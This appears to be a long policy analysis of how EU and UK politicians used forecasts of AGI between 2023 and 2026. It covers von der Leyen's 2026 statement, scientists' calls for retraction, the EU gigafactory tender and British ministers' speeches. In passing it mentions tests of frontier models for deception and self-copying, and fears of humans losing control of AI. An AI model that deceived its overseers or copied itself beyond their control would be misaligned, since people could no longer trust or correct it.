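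That petition, however, doesn't show when its signatories expected superintelligence. Somebody might sign because it could arrive in three years, or because it could arrive in thirty and preparations will take that long. Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, neither of which sells AI models, did give a window for AGI of 2030 to 2040, possibly earlier.

Combs reports that the ICCL and similar groups have responded to the warnings by accusing technology executives of promoting fear to set countries against one another in a race that governments can supposedly win by investing. On this view, a warning about superintelligence can sell AI as effectively as a promise. That may be true of warnings from executives, but it does not explain well why a retired or university-based scientist would ask governments to prohibit the product.

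If the Commission had removed all three executives from its list, it could still have made a decent case for preparing for AGI within ten or fifteen years, but it would have had almost no support for the 2026 date.

### "Unscientific and inaccurate"

In the passage peberanek reproduces, the signatories wrote that the executives' statements were driven by profit and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". Formal proof is too much to demand of a forecast. Mathematicians can prove that no algorithm of a precisely described type will solve a certain problem in a reasonable time, but nobody can prove the year in which a technology will reach some level, and the older estimate of 2050 wasn't proven either.

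According to CADE, the signatories stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. It is fair to ask for such data, but the claim is overstated, because AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad is at least relevant. The disagreement is about whether success at such tasks shows anything about reasoning in general.

Mathematicians put that objection more precisely in the Leiden Declaration of 2026, which also warned governments about AI hype. Mind Matters quotes its warning that publicity about AI can mislead people by presenting success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's "general reasoning capacities". Like the earlier letter, the declaration mentions the developers' commercial incentive to exaggerate, but it also identifies this specific error, which readers can look for in any company's announcement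 without knowing anything about its finances.

More than 150 professors backed the declaration at first, and it later had over 2,300 endorsements, according to Leiden University (2026). The declaration objected to exaggerated claims about AI, but one supporter, the theoretical physicist and former Dutch education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf, also said that AI was transforming research and that automated proofs had affected mathematics especially deeply.

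The scientists who signed the November letter called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate". "Unscientific" can mean that a claim is false, that nobody has tested it, or that nobody could test it, and the Commission would have to answer each charge differently.

Von der Leyen's forecast was about 2026, so the scientists could not have shown in November 2025 that it was false. They seem to have had a slightly different claim in mind, since they summarised her statement as saying that AI "is nearing human reasoning". That claim is about the present and could in principle already have been wrong.

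The strongest of these charges is that nobody had tested the claim. Press accounts of the Commission's reply to the ICCL mention no test that an AI system had passed or was about to pass. The possibility that an untested claim may turn out to be true does not make the request for a retraction unreasonable. Scientific journals retract papers whose data they cannot trust, even when the conclusion might be correct, because readers should not have to hope that it happens to be right.

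The charge that the claim was untestable also has some merit. The word "approach" is so vague that von der Leyen's defenders could cite almost any progress during 2026 as proof that she was right, and her critics almost any remaining weakness as proof that she was wrong. But a claim too vague to test is also too vague to be inaccurate, so the signatories can't really make both complaints about the same reading of her words. They might have done better to ask her what an AI system would have to do by the end of 2026 for her to be right.

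### Credibility, the bubble and public money

The signatories argued that von der Leyen had damaged Europe's standing as a trusted source of scientific knowledge by repeating American companies' marketing without checking it. According to Combs, they also thought that relying on executives could weaken the Commission's ability to regulate their companies. CADE's summary adds that the Commission buys AI systems as well as regulating them, so its staff need to be able to judge what suppliers tell them.

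The point about regulation and purchasing is persuasive. An official who accepts a seller's forecast may pay too much for the product, or delay writing rules for the current generation because they expect a better one soon. The damage to Europe's reputation is harder to establish. The forecast was a passing example in a speech about budgets, and if AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, as von der Leyen said she expected, the speech might raise the Commission's reputation for foresight.

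Expecting rapid progress in AI can also lead people to want stricter enforcement of the law, as it did for Bengio, Russell and several Members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They signed a separate open letter to von der Leyen from researchers and civil-society groups. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, the letter asked the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers over the riskiest general-purpose models.

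The signatories also wrote that "baseless AI hype" was contributing to a significant speculative bubble. In a bubble, investors pay more for assets than the eventual profits will justify, which can happen even when the technology works. Many investors in internet companies lost their money in 2000, although the internet went on to change most people's lives. AI could likewise come to reason as well as people while competition between developers kept prices so low that shareholders earned little. Evidence of a bubble is therefore a reason to be careful with public money, but it is nearly useless for predicting when AI will reach a given level.

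A single sentence at a budget conference is also unlikely to have moved share prices. The argument is stronger when applied to the EU's own spending, where such a sentence could matter if it reflected how officials were thinking. Shrishak and Birhane report that the Commission's internal chatbot, GPT@EC, will cost an estimated €7 million over three years, and that it runs on cloud contracts under which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024.

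These are weak examples of spending caused by a forecast of human-level AI. Whether a tool that helps officials draft and summarise documents is worth buying depends on what it does now. The cloud contracts began well before ChatGPT existed, and the Commission would have needed cloud computing even without chatbots.

Their figures on data centres are more relevant. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and 48% of the electricity in the Dublin and Meath area in 2023. Whether so much new capacity is worthwhile depends on how much AI people will use years from now, so an inflated forecast could do damage. Showing that officials chose the target because they expected AGI would still require evidence from the plans themselves.

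### Harms that already exist

Shrishak also argued that the hype drew attention away from the "discrimination, privacy-violations, psychological and environmental harms" that citizens already face from AI. *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI hype statement* reproduces a longer version of the quotation, in which he added that companies were exploiting workers and stealing creative work, and that von der Leyen was promoting hype that served these companies instead of dealing with the harms.

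An essay in Scientific American had earlier made much the same case, urging regulators to listen to scholars and activists who use peer review and study what AI is doing now. Walsh gives two examples of governments misusing data, one by the Dutch administration and one by the British government, which decided to cut the benefits of people who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin. As he describes it, the British case does not seem to have required especially advanced AI. A government can do this kind of harm with a simple rule and a bad database, which supports Shrishak's view that regulators need not wait for smarter machines.

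This argument does not depend on whether the forecast was right. Even if human-level AI were a year away, officials might neglect people whom existing systems had wrongly refused a benefit. Those wrongful refusals are also not evidence that the forecast was wrong.

The argument assumes that attention to future AI comes at the expense of attention to present harm. This is quite plausible for the staff who enforce the law, because their time is limited and working on one case leaves less time for others. It is much less plausible for a president's speech. If von der Leyen had left AI out of her speech, she would most likely have used another example of unpredictability, and people refused benefits would have been no better off. Some of the work also overlaps, since officials who can test a model for dangerous abilities will probably find it easier to test one for discrimination.

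### How the Commission responded

The spokesperson who told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for 2026 also argued for flexible plans that do not depend on forecasts from five or ten years earlier. The spokesperson said responsible planning was "not guessing the future" but preparing for several possible ones. That principle is hard to fault, but the speech did not follow it, because it offered one scenario with one date.

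Von der Leyen had said that AI would *approach* human reasoning. The spokesperson denied a prediction of *human-level* AI, a stronger claim that she had not made, so the two statements are technically compatible. Most people would have taken the reply to mean that the Commission no longer stood by the forecast. If that was the intention, the Commission could easily have issued a correction.

Neither von der Leyen nor the Commission appears to have withdrawn or corrected the statement. The reported reply did not defend the executives as sources or promise to check such claims in future. According to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*, the Commission should answer letters from the public within 15 working days under its code of conduct, so a reply was due by 1 December 2025. If von der Leyen wrote back to the signatories, neither side seems to have publicised it.

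The request for impartial evidence should have been the easiest to grant, because the Commission already had people to ask. acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science* (2024) reports that in April 2024 scientists nominated through the Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism advised Commissioners on the use of AI in science. By mid-2025 the Commission was also recruiting a panel of independent experts under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) had praised the Commission for requiring the panel's members to have no conflicts of interest.

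The panel might not have caught the sentence. It did not yet exist when von der Leyen spoke, and its main job is to advise on carrying out and enforcing the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). An expert panel can also correct a speech only if somebody sends it the draft. The signatories' request would have had more practical effect if they had asked for a rule that any forecast about AI in a president's speech be sent to an independent scientist first.

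The Commission has to answer MEPs' written questions, so any MEP could have made it say whether it stood by the statement, but none appears to have asked. In June 2026, 41 centre-left MEPs did raise a related concern, a possible conflict of interest in von der Leyen's choice of the Siemens chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as the EU's envoy for industrial AI, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*. Their concern resembles the signatories' but has stronger grounds, because the Commission could have looked for better evidence than Altman's blog post at any time, whereas an envoy with a stake in the industry would be advising it from the inside for as long as he held the post.

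## How the expectation of AGI entered EU plans

Six weeks before von der Leyen told the budget conference that AI would soon approach human reasoning, the European Commission had included a similar expectation in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a programme of measures to make the EU a leader in AI. The plan, dated 9 April, said the next generation of frontier models (the most capable ones) was "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". It described AGI as able to tackle highly complex and diverse tasks, "matching human capabilities".

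This wording is bolder than her speech because it uses the term AGI, but more cautious because it gives no year. "Towards" is as vague as "approach" was in the speech.

The Commission cited no evidence for the expectation. Its plan has footnotes for the number of AI start-ups in the EU and the share of companies that had adopted AI by 2024 (13.5%), but none for AGI. The only support is in the preceding sentence, where officials wrote that in two years AI models had moved from processing text to reasoning, handling other media and acting as agents. They then wrote that this trend would continue, which is probably true but doesn't show how far the next generation will get. The plan cites von der Leyen's Paris speech only for her funding announcements.

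### What the forecast supports

The AGI passage introduces the case for *AI gigafactories*, very large data centres to be funded jointly by public and private money. The best-equipped supercomputers in the EU's existing network of "AI factories" had up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. A gigafactory would have more than 100,000 and would train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The Commission wanted to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. AGI comes up once more, a page later, as a reason to help AI companies raise capital.

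The other measures do not depend on the forecast. The European Commission justified the AI factories, in which total investment was to reach €10 billion by 2027, by the needs of start-ups, researchers and industry, and it gave similar reasons for the measures on data, skills and adoption. The plan also gives other reasons for the target of tripling data-centre capacity, which Shrishak and Birhane criticise. Officials argued that Europe relies heavily on cloud infrastructure under foreign control, that permits for a data centre often take more than 48 months, and that businesses and public administrations will need more capacity by 2035. Officials may have overestimated that need, but none of the three arguments depends on AGI being near.

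The expectation of AGI only partly explains the gigafactories. The Commission also defended them as a way for Europe to keep its strategic autonomy, and that argument holds for existing AI, as the American block on Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 showed. But autonomy doesn't explain their size. A hospital adapting a model to its own records, or a university running many small experiments, could use several medium-sized machines. The main reason to put 100,000 processors in one facility is to train a very large model.

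Even that strictly requires only the weaker forecast that larger models will continue to be worth more than they cost to train, not a forecast of AGI. A company might want a slightly better model for ordinary commercial reasons. The Commission could have made and defended this weaker claim, which would have been much easier to check against past models.

### The gigafactories in late 2026

The Commission had planned to open the official call for bids in the last quarter of 2025. Orru (2025), in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*, reported a first postponement, to January or February 2026. The call opened on 30 July 2026, by which time the maximum number of gigafactories had risen from five to seven, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and participating countries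 buy supercomputers. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the intended total funding at about €30 billion, a third of it public.

According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, bidders would build the two kinds of site in two phases. National governments are to match the EU's contribution.

| Kind of site | Number | EU money per site, phase one | EU money per site, phase two | Final size, compared with the largest AI factory |
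|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (lot 1) | Up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | 3 times |
| Large (lot 2) | Up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | At least 4 times |

If all seven sites went ahead, the EU would pay up to €5 billion. Phase one would take only €1 billion of that (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million), which is also the amount of EU money now available, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. In phase one, the medium sites must match the largest existing AI factory, and the large sites need up to twice as many processors. Ordinary research and industry could probably use machines of that size.

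The expansion to three or four times the largest factory depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen was promoting that budget when she made her forecast, so the forecast was more closely tied to a spending decision than its place in the speech suggests.

No construction has begun. Nobody had submitted a bid by 22 October, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), although companies often wait until a deadline is close. The deadline then moved from 12 November to 3 December. On 5 November the organisers gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the large sites later got until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas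 amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, called the delay very regrettable but understandable, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

Companies have also lost some of their enthusiasm. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, but only about 10 companies were still interested shortly before bidding opened, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid but was wary of the economics. Fakti.bg, relaying another outlet's interviews, says the main worry is demand, because very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own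 models. The tender requires an even split between training and running models, but people in the industry estimate that current demand is about 30% training and 70% running. *The AI Gigafactory*, an essay on a March 2026 roundtable in Amsterdam, reports that every expert there agreed there was no clearly justified business case.

Companies would presumably be eager to secure the capacity if they believed that the next generation of models would bring a leap towards AGI and that Europeans could build those models. Their hesitation may mean that they doubt one or both of these claims, though uncertain public funding would put them off in any case.

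Huang and Altman, two of the three executives whose forecasts the Commission cited to the ICCL, run companies that could gain directly from the gigafactories. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia and two other American chip companies to secure hardware for the sites. According to Orru, OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filed expressions of interest in joining the consortia. Nothing suggests that Huang or Altman made their forecasts with the gigafactories in mind, and Huang spoke a year before the plan appeared.

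### Whether the AGI wording survived

EuroHPC JU's press release of July 2026 and its summary of the call do not mention AGI. They justify the gigafactories on grounds of competitiveness, technological independence and the needs of researchers, public authorities and smaller companies. Training "frontier" models remains one of several purposes. ITPro quotes Virkkunen calling the computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates", which refers to the pace of development but not to what it will lead to. The Commission's one-year review, which PubAffairs Bruxelles carried as *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, similarly describes the new capacity as something researchers and start-ups need to build models.

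Industry had been making the same case. In March 2026 the European AI Forum, a lobby group for more than 3,000 European AI companies, supported the gigafactories as infrastructure for "industrial sovereignty and future competitiveness" in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026).

Officials stopped citing AGI in the programme's public justification while its budget and maximum number of sites grew. The simplest explanation is that the forecast was never essential and officials found that sovereignty was a more persuasive argument. Or they may have dropped an embarrassing word and kept the plans it had helped to shape. The required size has hardly changed. EuroHPC JU asks for at least three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI factories have, which is 75,000 to 100,000 if the 2025 figure for those factories still holds. The Commission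 does not seem to have withdrawn the 2025 passage.

### "Policymaking by speculation"

Shrishak and Birhane argue that claims about AGI are "not mere words", because officials write them into policies that taxpayers then fund. Their first example is the sentence about AGI in the Commission's action plan. Their second is the Commission's later Apply AI strategy, which promotes an "AI first" policy under which organisations consider AI as a potential solution whenever they make strategic decisions. The two see this as imposing AI on people regardless of its merits. They also mention Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who endorsed Huang in a speech about digital sovereignty.

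Besides the spending on chatbots and cloud services, Shrishak and Birhane point to harms that never appear in the Commission's accounts. Data centres use a large share of Ireland's electricity, and the country's Environmental Protection Agency has warned that Ireland is not on track to meet its 2030 emissions targets. Google and Meta have donated millions to communities near their data centres, which Shrishak and Birhane consider a small price for better publicity.

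They are right about the action plan, because a government should not open its case for a €20 billion programme with an unsourced forecast. The "AI first" example is weaker, because the policy depends on whether AI is useful now. Considering AI is also less than adopting it, though an official who has to explain every decision not to use it may feel pushed towards it. Their article does not mention the gigafactories, although these are the one large measure that the Commission tied to AGI, on the same page as the sentence they quote.

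The scientists who objected say policymakers should stop talking about AGI and superintelligence in this way. That would have kept the bad sentence out of the plan, but it would also make it harder for officials to ask what to do if the forecast turned out to be roughly right.

### The case for preparing

Negele and colleagues begin their report by quoting both von der Leyen's speech and the action plan as signs that people in government increasingly assume AGI may come soon. They then examine that assumption themselves, and find European governments unprepared for AGI within the report's window of 2030 to 2040.

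Negele and colleagues also looked at what goes into AI models. Since 2020, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year and the amount of training data about 3.6-fold. Better algorithms have also made each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year. Multiplying the gains from computing power and algorithms (5 × 3) gives a 15-fold annual increase in what they call "effective compute". They then asked whether anything would clearly stop this growth. Developers had nearly run out of good text on the internet, but models can now learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Electricity is a tighter limit, since AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's entire generating capacity.

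The researchers found no obstacle that would make AGI implausible in the near term. They also cite experts who expect training runs about 1,000 times larger than the largest existing model's before 2030. At fivefold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years, so this forecast leaves almost no room for the slowdown that the researchers consider possible. More importantly, evidence that the inputs can keep growing does not establish how much growth AGI requires. The researchers acknowledge that a model able to automate hours of programming could not reliably run a small vending-machine business.

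The funding for this evidence was reasonably independent of the developers. The two organisations paid for the work from their own income and philanthropic gifts, and the Centre for Future Generations does not accept primary support from corporations. However, the Centre campaigns for a public European laboratory to train frontier models, so it has a policy to promote.

The forecasts are partly independent. Company leaders are only one of the five groups in the review that Negele and colleagues rely on, and a window of 2030 to 2040 would still hold without them. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of AGI by the late 2020s at about 25%, whereas a 2022 survey of other successful forecasters produced much later dates. But all of these people could read what the executives were saying, so their errors may not be fully independent. Most of the figures on growth come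 from outside researchers, mainly Epoch AI, but a chart showing that models do better when they "think" for longer comes from OpenAI. Negele and colleagues still give much better support than the Commission did, because readers can see where each claim comes from and discard the parts they distrust.

Negele and colleagues also argue that a country able to automate much of its labour and research could outproduce its rivals. It could gain a military advantage through faster planning, large fleets of autonomous weapons, stronger cyberattacks and perhaps new kinds of weapon. Rivals who foresaw this might race to catch up, or try to hold the leader back with export controls or sabotage. Europe would start from a weak position, with about 5% of the world's AI computing power against roughly 75% in the United States, and with models six to twelve months behind the best.

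These claims are conditional, and the researchers note that experts disagree about how far AGI would change existing power structures. A lead of a few months might matter enormously if AI sped up its own development, but very little if other countries could buy or copy the same systems. The paper that appeared in May 2026 is the same report without the executive summary, so it should not count as a second source for these claims.

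The paper recommends that the Commission president order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A politically authoritative and technically credible figure would lead the work, finish it within months and present it to the heads of government. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without becoming dependent, how societies should prepare for lost jobs and new security threats, and what international rules to seek. The paper also explains why the Commission might have relied on American executives. Europe has few leading developers of its own, so its officials often depend on outsiders for information, and the EU's AI Office has a focused mandate and a relatively limited budget.

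Shrishak and Birhane would probably object that a report on preparing for AGI treats it as a serious prospect before anyone has shown that it is one. But even if AGI had only a one in ten chance of arriving by the mid-2030s, a few months of expert work would be a worthwhile, low-cost precaution, while spending €10 billion of public money on gigafactories would need other reasons. Negele and colleagues warn that premature investment could also be very costly, so an honest preparedness report might well advise the Commission to build fewer gigafactories.

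## British politicians and their critics, 2023 to October 2026

Rishi Sunak, Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall each gave prominent speeches about AI between 2023 and early 2026 without naming a year for AGI. Von der Leyen had come close to naming one. The three listened to AI executives but mostly quoted them on other subjects. The one timeframe that became famous, "two years", came from an adviser, and the headlines left out most of the detail in the adviser's remarks.

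### The "two years" of 2023

In May 2023 Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street. The government's summary of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. Within a week all three executives had signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio also signed it, so a politician who repeated it was relying on scientists as well as on people with a commercial interest in AI.

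On 5 June Matt Clifford, a technology investor advising Sunak on AI, described two dangers in an interview with TalkTV. One was an intelligence greater than our own that nobody knew how to control, for which he gave no date. The other was people using AI to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, which he thought could kill "many humans, not all humans", given where he expected the models to be in two years' time. Headlines reported the deaths and the two years, and a hurried reader could easily have concluded that AI itself might turn on humanity by 2025. Clifford responded on Twitter that the risks were real but that there was a wide range of views and a lot of nuance.

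Clifford's two-year forecast was about what models might help people to do, which is a much lower threshold than AGI. He said only that this could happen, so the absence of such an attack by June 2025 does not show that he was wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. That is a developer's judgement about its own product, but the risk it describes is roughly the one Clifford had forecast.

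Sunak was more cautious. At the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, he said that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the statement on extinction, but added that some experts thought it would never happen and told people not to lose sleep over it. Alongside the speech, his government published its own analysis of the risks, which he had relied on. The Commission, by contrast, gave its sources for von der Leyen's sentence only after the ICCL asked for them.

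### What the developers could not tell Kyle

Kyle became the minister responsible for AI after Labour won the election of July 2024. That autumn, Fraser reported in *Peter Kyle*, a profile for The House magazine, that Kyle said he had sat with the people creating the frontier models, and "not one of them has been able to tell me" what their technology would be able to do in three months.

The Commission later cited the heads of two of these companies in support of a forecast that looked much further ahead than three months. If the developers could not say what their own products would be able to do by Christmas, there is little reason to trust their forecasts for the year after next.

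That conclusion may be too strong. A developer may not know which new skills the next model will have and still know roughly how fast models are improving, just as someone who cannot say whether it will rain on 10 July can be confident that July will be warmer than January. The developers may also have known more about unreleased products than they wanted to tell a minister. And Kyle was partly joking. He had been asked about jobs, and he went on to say that he had seen many studies of the subject, all slightly different, which agreed only that politicians would always be needed.

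His remark counts more against forecasts that tie a particular ability to a particular date, such as "approach human reasoning" by "next year", than against a statement that AI will probably be much more capable in ten years. The first kind of forecast is still specific about timing when, as here, the ability is vague.

In January 2025, Kyle looked slightly further ahead. He told PoliticsHome that it was very hard to see "more than a year or 18 months out" which industries or parts of the country AI would disrupt (*Tech Secretary Says He Will Take The Flak If AI Expansion*, 2025). He also said that he used ChatGPT as a tutor, to learn where an innovation had come from and who had developed it. This is a sensible way to learn the basics of a subject, but it means that a minister is learning about the AI industry partly from one of its products.

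On 5 November 2024 Lord Strasburger asked Kyle how seriously he took Hinton's warnings that people could lose control of AI. Kyle replied that the potential dangers had to be taken very seriously, given "the exponential growth in its capacity and power", and that nothing about the way AI develops is inevitable (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He gave no date. He promised a law that would make the AI Safety Institute more independent of his department and require developers to submit models for testing before release, which they had so far agreed to do voluntarily.

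A month later Kyle told MPs that he wanted to fund some research for ten years at a time. He argued that three-year grants waste time because researchers spend the first year setting up and the last 18 months worrying about what comes next (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). He also hoped that longer funding would attract private investors. The following May, von der Leyen argued nearly the opposite, citing AI as a reason not to fix spending years in advance. Both positions are defensible, since a laboratory needs stability more than an entire budget does. But if Kyle had expected AI to match researchers before the parliament ended, he would surely have had to explain why a ten-year research grant still made sense.

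His most alarming reported remark also gave no date. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* quotes him warning at a security conference in Munich that it "would be catastrophic" if people could no longer oversee and control the most advanced AI. The remark describes how bad that would be and doesn't imply that it is likely. When he left the job in September 2025, the government had still not introduced the promised bill or even consulted on one.

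### Why ministers quoted Huang

The British ministers did rely on Huang, one of the Commission's three executives. Kyle reported Huang's view that Britain was in a "Goldilocks" moment, with the right mix of universities, start-ups and ambition for investors, in *Peter Kyle’s speech at Giant Ideas* (June 2025). He repeated it in September in *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*. Kendall, his successor, repeated it four months later in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026) and added, "And he is right."

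Huang had a more direct interest in Britain's computing plans than in any forecast of AGI. The government was spending £1 billion to increase its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and Nvidia sells the chips such computers use. Huang's praise for Britain wasn't independent advice, because it came just as the government was about to place a large order.

Kendall followed the quotation from Huang with figures. British AI start-ups had raised £6 billion in 2025, 80% more than in 2024, and British science and technology companies had received more venture capital than those of France, Germany and Switzerland combined. Readers can check these figures without relying on Huang, unlike the forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, which nobody had a way to verify in 2025.

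Kyle similarly cited a measurement at Mansion House, saying that the computing power needed to train leading AI systems had doubled about every six months for a decade. That is 20 doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase, and equals fourfold growth each year, slightly below the fivefold annual growth since 2020 that Negele and colleagues report. A minister does better to quote this figure than a predicted date, because it describes the past, outsiders can recalculate it, and quoting it does not require a guess about how much more growth is needed before machines reason as people do.

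### "An Industrial Revolution in a decade"

Kendall came closest to giving a timeline at the end of her speech on 28 January 2026, when she said that the country was on the cusp of "an Industrial Revolution in a decade". She cited nobody for this and mentioned Hassabis only as one of Britain's leading figures in AI. He had made a similar prediction the previous summer, when he told the Guardian that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster.

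Taken literally, her phrase is a bold forecast. It is almost the definition of "transformative AI". In the forecasts Epoch AI reviewed in 2023, individual experts and forecasting communities gave transformative AI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2030. A decade from January 2026 allows until 2036, but a careful speaker would still have said that it might happen.

The rest of the speech suggests Kendall did not mean it literally. She told the public that some jobs would go and others would replace them, as "is always the case" with new technologies. She promised to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030 and set up a unit to study the future of work, with employers and trade unions on its panel. These policies suit a powerful but fairly ordinary technology. A short course in using AI would not protect many jobs for long if machines could do nearly everything people do by the mid-2030s.

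She also rejected the ambition behind the EU's gigafactories. Britain, she said, should become the fastest G7 country to adopt AI rather than try to beat the United States or China at building the biggest data centres. She reasoned that the countries that gained most from earlier technologies were the ones that used them most widely, regardless of who had invented them.

The Commission could waste billions on gigafactories if AGI is a long way off, whereas Kendall's plan would still make sense because it depends on tools that already exist. But her plan would look inadequate if the executives are right that AGI is near, because Britain would then depend on foreign companies for the most important technology in the world. She acknowledged part of this risk, saying that AI was too important for Britain to depend entirely on other countries in defence, finance and health care.

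Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative opposition peer, gave the most specific date in a British debate. When the House of Lords discussed superintelligence on 3 February 2026, he said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. He named no source, but his range was a reasonable summary of expert opinion. Grace and colleagues' survey had given 2047 for a demanding version of human-level AI, and the next survey in the series, seven months after he spoke, gave 2042.

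He made two smaller mistakes. He took a survey's 50% date to mean that most experts expect AGI around then, which doesn't follow because the date comes from averaged forecasts. He also treated AGI and "the singularity" as the same thing. The singularity usually means a point after which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can predict what follows. AGI might lead to that, but it might equally stall for lack of chips or electricity.

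In that debate, the government's spokesperson cited the AI Security Institute rather than executives or surveys. The institute had run more than 30 tests on frontier models in the previous couple of months, looking among other things for deception and for whether a model could copy itself. The Commission had no equivalent to cite when the ICCL asked about von der Leyen's speech. But the institute's position was weaker than ministers made it sound. City AM had reported in September 2025 that the institute lacked statutory powers, so it depended on developers' cooperation.

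Some of the government's supporters thought it was taking the executives too lightly. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for an international ban on developing superintelligence and a British law to enforce it. It cited OpenAI's admission that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and the company chiefs' warnings of extinction. The scientists' letter had dismissed these same people as salesmen, but the article used their admissions as evidence. It gave no date for superintelligence, and its argument hardly needs one, because if nobody knows how to control such a system, that is a reason to stop whether it is three years away or thirty, though the urgency would differ.

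### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, alarm about AI came from inside Anthropic, one of its developers. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher there, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei, the company's head, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for control over the speed of AI development. Darren Jones, a Labour politician and former Treasury minister under Keir Starmer, then cited Hubinger's estimate in a letter.

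Jones named Hubinger, whose reasons his readers could examine, whereas von der Leyen had written only "we expect." Amodei's essay is harder to judge because his call for the industry to slow down is not entirely against his interest. He appears to be arguing against his own sales, which would make him more believable than when he predicts a country of geniuses, but a company near the front can also gain from a slowdown that holds its rivals where they are.

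Hubinger's number contains a timeline, although it doesn't look like one. For AI to cause extinction within ten years, two things have to happen: somebody builds a sufficiently dangerous system in that time, and the system (or somebody using it) then kills everyone before the ten years are up. The chance of both is

P(extinction within 10 years) = P(dangerous AI within 10 years) × P(extinction within 10 years, given such AI)

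Neither factor can exceed 1, so if their product is more than 10%, each factor must also be more than 10%. Anyone who accepts the estimate therefore accepts at least a 10% chance of extremely dangerous AI by 2036.

That part is not extreme. The 2023 survey put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives roughly 28% by 2036. If the first factor is 28%, the second has to be more than about 36% (0.10 / 0.28). So Hubinger and the average researcher probably disagree less about when such AI will arrive than about what happens afterwards. This calculation is rough, because a system could be dangerous before it matched people at everything.

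Other estimates of the same outcome are mostly lower, and they cover different periods. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three decades. The 2023 survey asked researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question about the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100. It surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events.

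| Who | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | 10 years |
| Hinton, 2024 | 10% to 20% | 30 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, median | 5% | No fixed period |
| AI experts, 2022, median | 3% | To 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022, median | 0.38% | To 2100 |

If Hinton's risk were spread evenly over his 30 years, it would be 3.5% to 7% per decade, which is below Hubinger's figure. But Hubinger's estimate is not a fringe opinion. In the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, though they did not say it would happen by 2036.

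By this time Andy Burnham was prime minister and Kanishka Narayan was his AI minister. Earlier in Burnham's premiership, the chair of a House of Commons committee had asked Narayan how the country's approach to AI in the economy should change over the parliament. Narayan asked to be forgiven for concentrating on "a diagnosis of the present" instead of a forecast.

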